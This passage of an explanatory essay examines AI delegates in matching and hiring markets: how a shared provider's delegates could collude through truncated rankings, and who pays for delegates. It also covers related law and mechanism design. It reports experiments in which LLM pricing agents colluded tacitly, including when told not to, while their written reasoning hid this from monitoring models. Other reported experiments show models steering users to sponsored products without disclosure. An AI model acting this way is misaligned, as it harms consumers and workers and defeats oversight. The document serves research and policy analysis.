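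David Gale used an example with three workers and three firms to show Dubins and Freedman that one liar can gain without another losing. They had expected a stronger result, that whenever one liar gained, another had to lose.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f2 | f1 | f3 |
| w2 | f1 | f2 | f3 |
| w3 | f1 | f3 | f2 |
| f1 | w1 | w3 | w2 |
| f2 | w2 | w1 | w3 |

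Firm f3 accepts anyone. If everyone is truthful, w2 and w3 both propose to f1, which keeps w3. Worker w2 then proposes to f2, which drops w1 for her. Worker w1 proposes to f1, which drops w3, and w3 ends up with f3. All three workers get their second choice, while f1 and f2 get their first.

Worker w3 gains nothing by proposing to f1, but her proposal makes w1 and w2 lose their first choices. If her delegate leaves f1 off her list, w3 goes straight to f3, w1 gets f2 and w2 gets f1. Two workers gain and w3 loses nothing. The losers are f1, which drops from its first choice to its last, and f2, which drops from its first to its second.

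The new matching is unstable because w3 prefers f1 to f3, and f1 prefers w3 to w2. So w3, who did the favour, has the best reason to undo it. She could get her first choice with one call to f1, and w2 would lose her place there.

Omitting f1 from her list is harmless to w3 only if the provider has everyone's preferences right. If f2 actually prefers w1 to w2, an honest list would get w3 a job at f1, while the shortened list leaves her with f3. She takes that risk for no possible benefit in the match. Bailey and Tovey's minimally dishonest delegate would not omit f1, because it lies only when its own principal gains.

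A provider might arrange such a scheme unintentionally by advising people not to apply where they have no chance, which sounds sensible and also reduces congestion. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance makes the same change openly. It would remove f1 from w3's list because f1's temporary hold on w3 only starts a chain of rejections. In school admissions, where exam scores may fix the schools' rankings, the change could be a clear improvement because more pupils would get schools they like. In hiring, the change harms f1, which has a real interest in getting w1 and loses her.

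Firm f1 can defend itself by leaving w2 off its list, if the rules allow short lists. It then rejects her even when nobody better has proposed. She proposes to f2, which drops w1, and w1 proposes to f1, so f1 gets its first choice despite w3's lie. A firm that suspects collusion therefore has another reason to truncate its list, though it still risks ending up with nobody.

Huang's *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm* (2006) generalizes Gale's example. A "cabal" of proposers gain by trading partners in a cycle, as w1 and w2 do when they swap f1 and f2. "Accomplices" such as w3 make this possible by moving certain firms in their rankings below the one they would get anyway. Huang proves that this is the only way proposers can lie so that some of them gain and no liar is worse off.

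Every such scheme needs at least one accomplice who cannot gain from any scheme of this kind in that market. So w1 and w2 cannot repay w3 by taking turns, even if the group picks its lies at random. Taking turns works only if the liars accept some risk. In one of Huang's examples, three participants each get their third choice if all three tell the truth. Any of them can tell a lie that drops him to his fourth choice and raises one of the others to his first. If they draw lots to decide who lies, each one's expected partner rank improves from 3 to 2.67.

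Independent people may refuse to help even when helping leaves them no worse off. *Farsighted Collusion in Stable Marriage Problem* argues against Huang that some of the accomplices Huang describes could do better by holding out, because they would then join the group that gains. A shared provider does not have to persuade w3's delegate to help, and w3 may never see the list her delegate submitted.

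### When firms collude

Firms on the receiving side can collude more simply, by each truncating its list just below the best partner it could have in any stable matching. The result is the stable matching that all the firms like best. In the market of two workers and two firms, each firm lists only its first choice and gets it.

The firms' plan is harder to disrupt than the workers' plan, which leaves a blocking pair that might expose it. The firms' plan produces a matching that is stable under everyone's true preferences, so no worker and firm would both rather be matched with each other. Hosseini and Pathak report that it is also a strong Nash equilibrium, which means that no group of firms could all gain by changing their lists again.

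Some firms can collude without the rest. Shen et al., in *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, show that any subset of receivers has its own strong equilibrium, with a single outcome. According to a result that Hosseini and Pathak cite, the smallest group of receivers that can bring about their side's favourite matching by lying has about half of log n members when there are n participants on each side. For n = 1,000 that is three or four, although the formula is exact only in the limit of very large markets. If the group is chosen at random, nearly every receiver may have to take part. A shared provider's advantage would be knowing which of its clients need to lie to change the matching.

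When workers propose and firms collude, the workers bear the loss. *Sisterhood in the Gale-Shapley Matching Algorithm* (Gonczarowski and Friedgut, 2013) proves that if no lying firm ends up worse off, then no honest firm does either, and no worker ends up better off. Honest firms can therefore benefit from collusion they don't know about.

Firms can gain in this way only if they have more than one stable partner, and very few hospital programmes in the NRMP did. This limit does not apply to collusion by workers. Gale's example has only one stable matching, but w1 and w2 still gain by colluding because they get partners they could not have in any stable matching. About 5% of New York City students could have had a school they ranked higher, which gives a better idea of how many proposers might benefit.

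Institutions have coordinated without AI. *Two for One & One for All* (Hosseini, Umar and Vaish, 2022) mentions Chinese universities that formed "leagues" to run joint recruitment exams, which allowed them to manipulate admission results together.

### When a worker lies for a firm

A worker can also lie to help a firm hire a better employee. The following market adds one worker and one firm to the four participants from before.

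| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1 | f2 | f3 |
| w2 | f2 | f1 | f3 |
| w3 | f3 | f1 | f2 |
| f1 | w2 | w3 | w1 |
| f2 | w1 | w2 | w3 |

Firm f3 again accepts anyone. When workers propose truthfully, every worker gets her first choice, and f1 gets w1, its last choice. Only w1 ever proposes to f1, so f1 gains nothing by reordering its list.

Now suppose w3's delegate moves f1 to the top of her list. Firm f1 prefers w3 to w1 and rejects w1, who goes to f2. Firm f2 drops w2 for w1, w2 goes to f1, and f1 drops w3 for w2. Worker w3 then goes to f3, her true first choice. Firms f1 and f2 each get their first choice, although neither lied, and w1 and w2 each get their second.

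Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2020) study lies that an accomplice tells to help a receiver in *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*. They prove that an accomplice can do the most for a particular receiver by moving at most one name up the accomplice's list. If this leaves the accomplice no worse off, the resulting matching is also stable. In simulated markets with eight participants on each side and random preferences, 9.99% of receivers could gain through such an accomplice, compared with 4.18% who could gain by reordering their own lists.

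The comparison leaves out truncation. A receiver that may shorten its list can get its best stable partner without help, and an accomplice who loses nothing cannot get it a better one. In the example, f1 could have listed only w2. Accomplices therefore matter most where the rules require full rankings, or where a very short list would look suspicious.

An accomplice can help a receiver more if he accepts a worse partner. In one example with five participants on each side, the receiver gets her first choice, whom she would not get in any stable matching, while the accomplice drops from his first choice to his second. Ordinarily she would have to pay him for that, but a provider that represents both of them could make him bear the loss for her benefit, perhaps because she pays the provider more.

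One accomplice can also help the whole receiving side, as w3 did by making two firms better off and none worse off. In their 2022 simulations, Hosseini and colleagues found that roughly 10% more markets had a proposer who could do this than had a receiver who could do it by reordering their own list. They also show that an accomplice and a receiver who both lie can achieve more than either could alone, although the result may be unstable.

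According to an older theorem that Hosseini and Pathak cite, no coalition drawn from both sides can make all its members strictly better off. At least one member has to be an accomplice, who helps without getting a better match. Such coalitions are therefore hard for independent people to form, but a provider that controls all the lists could still form one. A shared provider like Jack & Jill is in a position to do this, although there is no evidence that it or any other provider has.

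Such a provider could not be faithful to everyone it serves, because when an accomplice helps the firms without harming itself, no worker gains and at least one loses. *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets* (2025), which studies several worker-firm pairs colluding in the same market, finds the same conflict between workers and firms.

### AI agents that set prices

These theorems describe how delegates could collude, but experiments are needed to show whether AI agents would do so without instructions. The main experiments test for collusion in pricing rather than matching. Specifically, they test for tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

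In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms its own AI pricing agent. The agents set prices repeatedly and saw each other's past prices, but could not send messages. The researchers told them to pursue long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or that the rival was a computer. The agents still settled quickly on prices above the competitive level.

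Small changes in the prompt's wording affected prices and profits. Repeating that the agent should focus on long-term profit brought profits close to a monopolist's. Mentioning that a lower price would sell more led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. To test why, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause. They report similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the original experiments.

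Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. They ran DeepSeek-R1 agents in a similar market and instructed each one to be either patient, meaning that it valued future profits, or short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
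| One with more data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that their results hold even when the firms use different pricing agents. The findings may differ because the two teams tested different kinds of differences between agents. Keppo and colleagues found that a difference in model size had little effect on collusion, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one, but that a different type of algorithm broke the collusion up.

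Delegates from one provider may share a model, a goal and a data source. This is close to the setup in which two agents colluded most. Employers that use different providers and compete with many others are closer to the bottom row of the table. Tacit collusion also relies on punishing rivals later, which a job seeker who enters the market once every few years can't do. Tacit collusion is therefore a more plausible danger among employers, who hire every year.

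Some AI agents have also divided up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which AI-run firms selling several products came to specialise in different ones without sending each other messages. The nearest equivalent in hiring would be employers that stop competing for each other's preferred candidates. Dividing a market is closer to a matching problem than setting a common price is, but the experiment had no equivalent of candidates choosing between employers.

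Communication seems to make collusion easier but not more profitable. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers in a two-sided market colluded more when they could message one another. They often earned less in the sessions where they colluded more, even though buyers faced inflated prices.

### AI agents that set wages

Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2023), in *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms*, studied collusion in the labour market. Two simulated firms each used a learning algorithm to set wages on a platform by trial and error, and workers chose between the firms according to the wage and how much they liked the task. In the model, the competitive wage is 19.6 and the fully collusive wage is 5.2.

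The outcome depended on a technical setting that determined which experience the algorithm learned from. Wages ended close to 19.6 in most runs when it learned from a sample of its past experience, but close to 5.2 in most runs when it learned only from its latest experience. An employer could switch from the first setting to the second without intending to collude, and wages would fall by almost three-quarters. With four or five firms, wages stayed near the competitive level under both settings.

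This market is closer to matching than the pricing experiments are, because workers care whom they work for. But the firms compete for workers in general, not for particular people. The algorithms also predate language models and need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Ground News' *When the algorithm determines wages* (2026) reports newer simulations by researchers at three European universities, which again showed that algorithms can learn to set very low wages when only a few firms compete.

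### When a platform and its sellers exploit the same delegate

A platform that ranks products and the sellers who describe them may each learn to exploit a customer's AI shopping agent. Affonso (2026) calls this "vertical tacit collusion", although the platform and the sellers are not rivals. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulated one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent with several biases, including a preference for products near the top of a list.

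| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumers' gains |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | Up 9.6% |
| Platform only | Down 27.0% |
| Both | Down 37.1% |

The loss with both effects is more than twice the 17.4% they would cause if they just added up, because the platform decides which products go where the agent is most easily swayed, and the sellers then exploit those places. When only the sellers learned, the better ones could afford more persuasive descriptions, so persuasion tended to steer the agent towards good products.

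The platform's choice of ranking largely determined whether sellers' tactics harmed consumers. The tactics helped consumers when quality made up at least a third of the ranking, and hurt them badly when the platform ranked only by sellers' bids.

A job board could do something similar by selling the top places in the list that a recruiter's delegate reads, while applicants tune their CVs to appeal to the delegate. But the shopping agent in Affonso's simulation is a formula whose biases come from other studies, so it cannot detect the manipulation or adapt. "Collusion" also overstates what happens in the simulation, because the platform and the sellers neither agree on anything nor respond to each other's strategies. With no agreement to break up, the remedy would be a less biased delegate or an honest ranking.

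### Should regulators certify AI agents?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that AI agents should have to pass behavioural tests before making decisions in real markets. Competition law punishes agreements between rivals but largely tolerates tacit collusion, on the assumption that people find it hard to sustain. The paper's DeepSeek-R1 agents sustained it even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents towards collusion or competition, and another AI model could not tell which from the agents' written reasoning. An investigator might therefore find no sign of intent in the instructions or the reasoning.

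Other researchers have also found an agent's written reasoning to be a poor guide. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a comparison in which the model whose reasoning was most faithful to its actions still kept prices above the competitive level.

The danger may be overstated. In the experiments, collusion usually weakens when there are more sellers or the sellers differ from one another. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions against colluding. The consultancy Keystone reports that two AI sellers competed rather than colluded in a market modelled on the one in Fish and colleagues' experiments, though it ran only a handful of trials. People can also change the result. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could either hand their pricing to an algorithm that had learned to collude or receive its advice,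 which they could overrule. Prices were lower in both cases than when people set them alone.

The certification paper replies that real markets also have features that make collusion easier than in the laboratory, such as stable competitors and predictable demand. The field evidence gives this reply some support. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that had a single local competitor. Margins rose once both rivals used pricing software, but not when only one did. However, that software was not built on language models, and the finance survey notes that few studies observe AI agents trading together in a live market.

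The paper also doubts that regulators could infer collusion from outcomes, because high prices can have innocent causes. But labour economists have had some success doing this. Delabastita and Rubens (2025), in *Colluding against Workers*, used production and cost data to study 227 Belgian coal firms between 1845 and 1913. Their method detected collusion through a cartel formed in 1897 without assuming beforehand that it existed. They had decades of records and the cartel was open, so tacit collusion among a few employers' delegates would be harder to detect.

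On this evidence, testing looks most worthwhile where a few employers, or one provider, dominate a market. In a matching market, a pricing test would miss a delegate that leaves f1 off w3's list to help two other clients. Testing w3's delegate alone would miss it too, since the omission benefits only other people. The tester would have to run all the provider's delegates together and compare their lists with the preferences they were given.

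### How antitrust law has treated clearinghouses

American law has dealt with one matching clearinghouse directly. In 2002 a group of doctors sued the NRMP, other medical organisations and some teaching hospitals, arguing that the match restrained competition and held down residents' pay. Congress intervened in 2004 through the Pension Funding Equity Act. One provision confirms that running or taking part in a residency match does not violate antitrust law, and bars plaintiffs from using participation as evidence of a violation. A federal court dismissed the doctors' case later that year.

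The provision does not protect hospitals that agree on what to pay. It does not mention hospitals that coordinate their rankings, so it is unclear whether it would protect a shared provider that coordinated rankings for them. It covers only residency matching, so a commercial hiring service remains subject to the ordinary rules.

The US Justice Department has already invoked those rules against shared software, in a case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues say the case targeted information-sharing, and they see support for its reasoning in their finding that unequal access to data weakens collusion. A provider that pooled confidential data from rival employers and used it to advise them all on wages would raise the same concern. According to the certification paper, California has since made it easier to allege collusion without direct evidence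 of a conspiracy.

Collusion over rankings would be harder to prove than collusion over pay, because it can leave every wage unchanged. If the firms' delegates truncated their lists together, w1 would have to show that she lost a better job. She would have no blocking pair as evidence, and each firm could say it was only being selective.

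## Who pays for the delegate, and does that bias the match?

Few people will build their own delegate, so a company will usually supply it, and someone has to pay that company. A provider that earns more from one match than from another can distort the match, even without coordinating any delegates.

### Where delegates come from

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues classify AI agents by who controls them. The user controls a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries her instructions and data from one site to another. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform where the deal takes place, like the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) discusses one example, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which compares products, fills the cart and makes routine purchases.

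The platform's agent is easy to set up and can use private data, so it may perform best on that platform. But it may favour what the platform wants to sell, and the user can't easily inspect it or take it elsewhere. An agent of the user's own can compare platforms, but it has less data, and a platform may slow or block it.

Platforms have reason to restrict outside agents. An outside agent saves a platform the cost of running its own, but the platform loses information about users and the chance to steer them. Shahidi and colleagues describe platforms that restrict agents through lawsuits, terms of service and technical rules. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, lets its customers charge agents per page collected.

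In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on the chapter, Rothschild is blunter about agents that businesses supply, arguing that they serve the business rather than the consumer they are supposed to represent. He also doubts that agents that imitate a person's clicks can last, because businesses see them as hostile. He expects people to end up with their own assistants that deal directly with businesses' agents. That depends on platforms letting these assistants and agents communicate, and a dominant platform can protect its position by refusing.

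A shared provider such as Jack & Jill doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its closest human equivalent is an estate agency that represents both the buyer and the seller of a house.

Who provides the delegate will matter more if delegates also make centralized matching practical. Shahidi and colleagues point out that freelance and dating platforms such as Upwork and Tinder don't use deferred acceptance partly because few people could rank thousands of options. An AI agent could write that ranking, but its provider would then control the most important input to the match.

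### What each kind of payment rewards

Human agents often charge a percentage of the deal. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI providers to have less pricing power, because software costs almost nothing to copy and performs the same without a commission. Prices could still rise with the stakes if more computing power gets better results. Once more computing power stops helping much, they expect the business to resemble web search, with agents offered free with advertising, bundled with other products, or sold by subscription.

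The table shows what would raise a provider's income under each arrangement, ignoring its reputation.

| Who supplies the delegate | Subscription | Fee per match | Sponsored placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company the user chooses | A longer search | Any match that is likely to succeed | Steering the user to whoever pays |
| The platform | A longer search on that platform | Matches made on the platform | Sending users to employers that buy places |
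| One company serving both sides | Pleasing the client who pays more or stays longer | Matching its own clients with each other | Selling one client's attention to another |

A fee per match rewards likely matches over good ones, because the provider earns nothing until its client has a partner. Suppose w1's delegate can put her forward for only one job this week. The job at f1 would be worth $20,000 to her, and she has a 50% chance of getting it. The job at f2 would be worth $12,000, and her chance is 75%. She does better on average by trying for f1, which has an expected value of $10,000, compared with $9,000 for f2. But a provider that earns $5,000 per hire expects $2,500 from f1 and $3,750 from f2, so it prefers f2. Firm f1 could reverse that by offering a fee above $7,500, but then the firms would be bidding for the delegate's recommendation.

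A subscription removes this bias towards easy matches, but the provider stops earning once w1 finds a job. At $30 a month, a delegate that finds w1 a job in two months earns $60, and one that takes six months earns $180. Two new customers referred by w1 who each stayed two months would make up the difference. Reputation may therefore keep the provider honest, provided w1 can tell a slow delegate from a difficult market. A flat price also gives the provider a reason to save on computing power.

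Sponsorship can do more damage in a matching market than in a shop. In the market of two workers and two firms, suppose f2 pays w1's provider to rank f2 first, although w1 prefers f1. The result is the same as when her delegate ranked f2 first by mistake: both firms get their first choice and both workers their second. The match has no blocking pair, so checking its stability would not reveal the payment. Although deferred acceptance gives w1 no reason to misreport her preferences, her provider can still misreport them for money.

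### What estate agents do when their interests differ

In a 2008 paper, the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared houses that American estate agents sold for clients with the agents' own houses. After adjusting for the houses' characteristics, they found that the agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer.

The commission explains why. Suppose an agent earns 2.5% of the price and gives half to the agency. Selling a $300,000 house for 3.7% more raises the price by $11,100, but the agent keeps only about $139 of that. This is little reward for more than a week of extra work, so the agent has reason to encourage the client to accept an early offer. An agent selling their own house gains much more by waiting.

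An agency that represents both the buyer and the seller has a different conflict. *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (Han and Hong, 2015) studied more than 200,000 sales in a large North American city between 2001 and 2009. In about 20% of them, the same agency represented both sides. Some of these were simply good matches, since a large agency has many houses to offer. But agencies often pay agents a bonus for in-house sales, and a buyer's agent can earn it by showing the agency's own houses first or by choosing unattractive houses from competitors to show the buyer.

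To separate the two explanations, Han and Hong used a law that took effect in March 2006 and required agents to tell clients in writing when an agency was acting for both sides. They compared agents who shared each commission with their agency, and so were more likely to be offered a bonus, with agents who paid it a fixed fee. Before the law, sharing commissions raised the chance of an in-house sale by 1.1 percentage points, and by 4.2 points when the seller's side offered a low commission. Both effects shrank substantially after the law took effect.

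Han and Hong then estimated how much each buyer would have valued houses inside and outside the agency. Buyers' own preferences explained 64.3% of in-house sales. The rest, about 7% of all sales in the city, were probably due to agents' promotion. Han and Hong also estimated that the law made buyers $690 million better off in total. These figures depend on their model of what buyers wanted, and they had to infer the bonuses from how agencies paid their staff.

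Sellers can also lose when one agency represents both sides. *The Impact of Dual Agency* (Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues, 2007) compared about 2,000 sales from before a 1984 Hawaii law that required similar disclosure with about 2,000 from after it. Dual agency lowered the sale price by 8.0% before the law and 1.4% after it. Clients did get some benefit in return, as these houses sold about 8% faster in both periods.

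Other evidence is less alarming. Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2012), in *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, found that dual agency had no overall effect on price in 10,888 sales on Long Island, New York. They found two opposing effects behind that average, one that hurt buyers and one that hurt sellers, but saw little reason to ban dual agency. Brastow and Waller (2013), in *Dual Agency Representation*, found that dual agency sales were more likely near the beginning or end of the seller's contract with the agent. A sale near the end may reflect an agent's fear of losing the commission, while an early one could be a quick, efficient match.

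An AI delegate should avoid the problem that Levitt and Syverson found, because waiting another ten days takes it almost no effort. The bias created by in-house bonuses is harder to avoid. An agency has to persuade each of its agents to promote its houses, and some will refuse, but a provider can bias every delegate it runs with one sentence in their hidden instructions. This bias is easier to test for, though, because a tester can run the same delegate hundreds of times and change only who is paying, which is impossible with a human agent.

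### Do AI agents favour sponsors?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, with 23 models acting as a travel company's booking assistant. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the assistant favour airlines that paid the company a commission. A user then asked it to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

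Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. So users' interests had some effect on the recommendations, but the models also steered users selectively, based on what they had inferred about them.

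Models that showed restraint in one respect did not always show it in another. When Claude 4.5 Opus did recommend a sponsored flight, it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender in 71% of trials.

All these models now have successors. Because the bias came from the company's instructions, the experiment is a good test of a provider with a conflict of interest, but it does not show that models favour advertisers unprompted. *The Quiet Bundling* found a bias without any sponsor. When AI coding agents had to choose a company's tools for adding AI to a program, Claude chose those of its maker, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When told that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude did not.

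Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A short request for a comparison table removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, except where the sponsored product was harmful. This would help w1 only if her delegate shows her the options before it acts, and the table wouldn't reveal a vacancy that the delegate left out.

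Chatbots can steer people, too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) argues that a chatbot is more persuasive than a page of search results because the same model answers the question, picks the products and describes them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the results from 2,012 participants. People selected randomly chosen e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they had ordinary search placement. But when participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, there was no significant evidence that those persuaded by the chatbot valued their book less. A person steered to the wrong employer would probably lose more than one steered to the wrong e-book.

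### Bringing a delegate does not stop the platform from steering it

A delegate with no sponsor still has to choose from what a platform shows it. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products at random and varied their prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

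Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it over a given rival by about 3.4, compared with 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also preferred different columns. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when the agent received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

All three models avoided products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those labelled "Overall Pick". A platform could therefore earn more by selling endorsements than by selling labelled advertisements. On a job board, the equivalent would be a "great match" badge that an employer had paid for. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) adds that even an accurate and balanced answer can steer someone, for instance by limiting the options considered.

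The choice of model also matters when nobody is paying. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted sales between products and moved the model's preference from the bottom row to the top. If many job seekers used the same delegate, an update could suddenly redirect their applications without any change in what they wanted.

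None of these experiments allowed a seller to reject the buyer. They show that payment and presentation can change a delegate's choice, but they don't measure how many matches would change as a result.

### Loyalty and disclosure

The law usually requires a human agent to be loyal to the principal, but the principal may not be the person the agent is helping. In the housing market that Han and Hong studied, the agent who showed a buyer around was usually the seller's sub-agent and owed legal duties to the seller. Many buyers did not know this. By 2000, some American states had tried to make buyers' agents clearly responsible to buyers, and Kadiyali and colleagues cite evidence from that time that sale prices fell as a result. A duty of loyalty can therefore change what agents achieve for their clients.

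An AI delegate is not a legal person, so somebody else would have to owe the duty of loyalty. Hadfield and Koh consider registering every AI agent to a person or company that is responsible for its actions. They note that courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they could not foresee. This reluctance is a serious obstacle when a delegate makes a strange mistake, but less so when a provider has accepted money to promote an employer. Hadfield and Koh also discuss making AI agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize. This looks worse than registration for dealing with conflicts of interest, because it could shield the company that profits from them.

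A shared provider cannot give undivided loyalty to w1 and f1 when they disagree about her salary. Massachusetts lets a real estate agency act for both sides only with the informed written consent of each. The provider could ask for similar consent and promise to apply a published rule to both sides, as a clearinghouse does.

Disclosure has the best evidence behind it, from Hawaii and from Han and Hong's study, and in both places the law required a specific written warning. Longer notices may achieve little. Consumer Federation of America (2020) cites one online contract that would take 86 minutes to understand fully, and research suggesting that people faced with such documents give up and hope the law protects them. AI agents don't tire of reading, and those in Allouah and colleagues' shop responded to sponsorship labels. Requiring platforms to label paid placements in a form that delegates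 can read might therefore work better than the same rule does for people. Wu and colleagues note that hiding a sponsorship may already break US federal law on deceptive practices.

### A right to bring one's own delegate

Disclosure is of limited use to someone who cannot switch to another delegate. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) asks whether a person who may do something on a platform should be free to have software do it for her. The proposed right is narrow. She could withdraw the delegation at any time, and the agent would act under her identity and could do only what she was allowed to do herself.

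One paper compares three regimes in a model with a user, an agent provider and a platform. If the platform can block any agent, the provider invests too little, because the platform can demand a share of the gains once the work is done. If users have an unconditional right to use agents on the platform, providers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. The third regime protects access for certified agents and lets the platform refuse others. It does best in the paper's simulations, which are illustrations and not estimates for any real platform.

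Their two examples suggest that hiring and dating may need different rules. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity involves a shopping agent that mainly saves its user time. The dispute between the messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao involves an agent that could read messages from people who never agreed to it. A dating delegate raises the same privacy problem.

Certification alone would not make a delegate faithful. Zhang and Xu's criteria include the user's authorisation, security, and limits on data and request rates. A delegate could meet all of them while taking money from f2. A certifier would also have to test for loyalty, for example by giving the delegate the same principal and vacancies twice and changing only which employer pays.

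For now, agents' access depends on platforms and courts. LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026. The next month the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on authentication, announced standards work with Google and Mastercard on payments by AI agents. Those standards are meant to confirm that an agent has permission to pay, not to assess whether it chose well.

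### Rules on AI in hiring

Hiring law mostly addresses the employer's software. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), and those for hiring systems now start on December 2, 2027.

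Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. Such an audit could miss a provider that favours its paying clients, as long as the provider does so equally across those groups.

Neither law was written for a delegate that works for the candidate. The European rules would probably cover Jack & Jill's employer-side agent if it evaluates candidates for European employers. They less clearly cover an agent that only chooses vacancies for a job seeker, though an employer's payment could bias that choice just as easily.

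## Can mechanism design keep a delegate faithful?

In economics, mechanism design is the search for rules under which self-interested people produce a good outcome. A strategy-proof rule removes a participant's reason to lie to the market. It does not make the participant's delegate loyal, because the rule works on whatever preference list the delegate submits. But good rules can make some kinds of disloyalty pointless and others easy to detect.

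### The revelation principle and the delegation stack

Suppose each participant in a market plays an equilibrium strategy that depends on their private preferences. A designer could replace the market with a machine that takes everyone's reported preferences and plays those same strategies for them. Nobody gains by lying to the machine, because a lie only makes it play a strategy that the participant could have played before and had no reason to choose. So a mechanism with honest reports can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves in equilibrium, a result known as the revelation principle.

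The revelation principle does not conflict with Roth's theorem, because the machine may misreport the preferences it receives. If firm f1 does best by listing only w2, it can tell the machine its true ranking and the machine will submit a list with only w2.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, points out that AI delegates now do in practice what this machine does in the proof. A principal with true preferences θ gives its delegate a report t. The delegate, which Dube calls a proxy, applies a rule π that turns the report into a message π(t), such as a bid or a ranking. The mechanism g turns everyone's messages into an outcome. The principal therefore faces the combination g∘π (first π, then g), which Dube calls the delegation stack. The machine in the proof is loyal by construction, but a real delegate may not be, in which case reporting true preferences to it may be a mistake.

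Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein note in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* that delegation can at best match a central decision where the revelation principle applies. The case for using a delegate therefore depends on factors the principle leaves out, such as the work of ranking thousands of jobs.

### When does it pay to lie to one's own delegate?

By changing its report, a principal can get its delegate to send some messages but perhaps not others. Dube calls the messages it can get the delegate's reach. Let U(m) be the principal's expected payoff when its delegate sends m and everyone else is honest with theirs. The delegate's within-range regret is

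W = (the largest U(m) for any m within reach) − U(π(θ)).

Dube's first theorem is that W equals the most a principal can gain by lying to its delegate. The proof takes one step, because choosing a report amounts to choosing among the messages the delegate can be made to send. Honesty is therefore best when the delegate already responds to an honest report with the message that is best for the principal.

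Dube tested the idea on auctions and left matching for later work, but the theorem assumes nothing about the mechanism. It therefore applies to the worker-proposing market in which w1 prefers f1, w2 prefers f2, f1 prefers w2 and f2 prefers w1.

| Delegate | W | Who lies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies w1's stated ranking | Zero | Nobody |
| Copies f1's stated ranking | Positive | f1 tells its delegate that only w2 is acceptable |
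| Works out the best list for f1 | Zero | The delegate, to the clearinghouse |

In the last row, f1 can afford to be honest with its delegate because the delegate lies well.

A delegate can have a low W and still serve its principal badly. If w1's delegate submits "f2 only" whatever she tells it, its W is zero because her report changes nothing, but she misses out on the job at f1. Dube therefore distinguishes W from ordinary regret, which compares the delegate's message with every message the mechanism accepts. A principal needs both W and regret to be low. In 60,000 random games, W was the smaller of the two 58% of the time.

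### Why a guardrail has a price

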